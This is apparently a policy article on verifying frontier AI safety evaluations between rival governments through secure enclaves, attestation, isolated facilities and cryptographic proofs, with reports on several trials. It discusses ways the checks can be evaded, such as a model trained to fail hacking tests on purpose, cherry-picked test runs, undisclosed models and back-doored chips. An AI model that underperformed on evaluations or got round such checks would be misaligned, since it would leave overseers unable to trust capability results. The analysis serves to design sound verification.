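To show that customers get the same model, the company could also serve it from an enclave that starts only if the weights match the tested hash. Schnabl and colleagues describe how each answer could then come with its own attestation. But developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A small correction and a month of training in hacking would both change the hash completely, so the hash can't show which one happened. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could be used to limit how far a model may drift from the tested version, but nobody has yet made such records safe enough for this use.

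### Where the protocol can fail

The attestation would be just as valid for a model that the company had trained to fail hacking questions. The agreed program could check for this by adding noise to the weights inside the enclave and rerunning the questions, though this won't expose every hidden ability. The laboratory also has to choose its prompts and tools before the test and can't adjust them later. A score of 31 is therefore still a lower bound on the model's ability.

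The company can't see whether the questions are fair. A laboratory that wanted American models to look dangerous could fill the test with tasks that any programming student could solve. One remedy would be to run the same sealed questions on an old open-weight model that both sides consider harmless. If that model scored 180, a high score for the new one would be weak evidence of danger.

A company might also run the protocol 27 times and show Beijing only the lowest score. The two sides can prevent this by recording each test in the public log before it starts, so that a missing result is visible. Beijing still couldn't tell from the log how often the company had rehearsed with its own questions.

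The enclave also cannot detect a more capable model that the company never submitted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes checking whether enough of a company's computing power is unaccounted for to have trained another model, and paying rewards to employees who report one. Intelligence agencies may notice a powerful model in wide commercial use. Scher and Thiergart expect them to have more trouble detecting a model that a government uses only for hacking or AI research, and those are the uses a rival would fear most.

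### What the trials have found

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other people's secret data, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

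Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 on Amazon's enclaves, which lacked graphics chips, the processors that normally run large models, so they had to use a compressed version of a small Llama model. It scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The enclave probably didn't cause the drop, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside it. But a rival would have reason to object if a company submitted a compressed model and then sold the full one. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on the graphics chip. The researchers thought that enclaves with graphics chips might reduce the cost to about five times the normal price.

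On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study ways to evaluate AI when the models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't mention testing between rival governments, and the example it gives of something to measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity. NIST's later updates report no results.

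The most realistic trial came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as the first such test of a proprietary model of this class. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

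The technical report by Trask and colleagues does not give the model's scores, so the trial is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini. It also lists several weaknesses. Removing Google's proprietary code from the system would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI accepted these terms, but a Chinese laboratory in its place would have had to trust Google for much of what the enclave was supposed to prove.

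### Whose hardware to trust

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now slow these tests down more than computing does. That is probably right for organisations that basically trust each other, but governments have far greater means to break into a chip. Baker and colleagues expect current enclaves to be hackable, and cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them for verification.

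Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because an attestation is worthless to anyone who thinks the manufacturer would help forge it. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced AI chips with similar features, but an American company would be unlikely to trust Huawei with its model weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each side can believe the attestation it prefers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak of the model's weights more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an American chip and a Chinese chip each have an independent 10% chance of containing a back door. If readers accept a score only when both chips report it, a forger needs a back door in both, and the chance that both have one is 1%. But one back door is enough to leak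 the weights, and the chance of at least one is 19%. Forgery would be even less likely in practice, because the two back doors would probably belong to opposing governments.

An isolated facility avoids this conflict by relying on physical security instead of the chip to protect secrets. The testing side brings computers it trusts to calculate the score, and the developer's side guards the facility. The difficulty is political, since an American company would have to load its best model onto Chinese computers and trust American guards to keep it from leaving the facility.

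Cryptography may eventually make the manufacturer less important. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that a model with a certain hash produced certain answers, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, which is too slow for a frontier model working for hours on a simulated attack. The proof also can't show that the company tried hard to elicit the model's abilities or that it submitted its best model.

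### Dangerous lessons and false reassurance

Testers can learn dangerous skills from the answers a model gives. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff read the model's answers. A Chinese laboratory with the same access to an American model whose refusals had been removed could request real attacks disguised as test questions without the company knowing. In a test between rivals, only the score should leave the enclave, so the agreed program would have to mark the answers. That suits hacking tasks, where a program can check whether the model stole the file. It is riskier for open-ended questions about biology, because another AI model would have to mark the answers and nobody could check its marking.

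Even a bare score helps the developer a little, because it shows whether the last round of training made the model better at hacking. The two sides could limit this help by agreeing on a small number of tests for each model.

A good result can also do harm if a company treats it as permission to release a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives an example of a possible conclusion from a short outside audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A company could easily turn that into an advertising claim that the model is safe, which would be especially persuasive if the US and Chinese governments had both signed the report. Yet a model that fails all 200 tasks might still succeed at about 1.5% of similar ones, and at more with better tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that certificates lapse when a company makes an important change to the model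 or its safeguards. The governments could also publish the score without declaring that the model had passed.

### Cost, readiness and politics

*Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that an outside test lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Continuous checks strong enough for a treaty could cost several million dollars a year. They might be possible by late 2027 if governments or companies invested heavily. The table uses these estimates for third-country testing and the isolated facility.

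| Design | Cost | Readiness | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the same open-weight models | Low | Possible now | Publish results that may embarrass their own companies |
| Exchanging methods | Very low | Possible now | Share techniques that may help rival developers |
| Third country or international body | $300,000 to over $1 million a test | Simple tests now, an agency in years or decades | Let foreigners test closed models |
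| Inspectors in an isolated facility | Probably millions of dollars a year | Not yet built | Put secret models on a rival's computers |
| Secure enclaves | Modest on suitable chips, plus legal work and code review | Tried between friendly organisations | Trust the chip's manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proofs | Far more computing than the test itself | Research stage for large models | Agree on the code and the model's hash |

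*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop governments before technical limits do. Export controls and secrecy laws could forbid some of these designs even if both sides wanted them.

The United States and China could begin with a joint test of two open-weight models, since that requires no new hardware and no access to secrets. If the two countries' laboratories got similar scores, an American company could offer an older closed model for testing in an enclave, as Google did with AVERI. The company would lose less if that model leaked than if its newest one did. Before anyone asked them to believe a result about the newest model, Chinese testers could find out which parts of the system they were unable to check.
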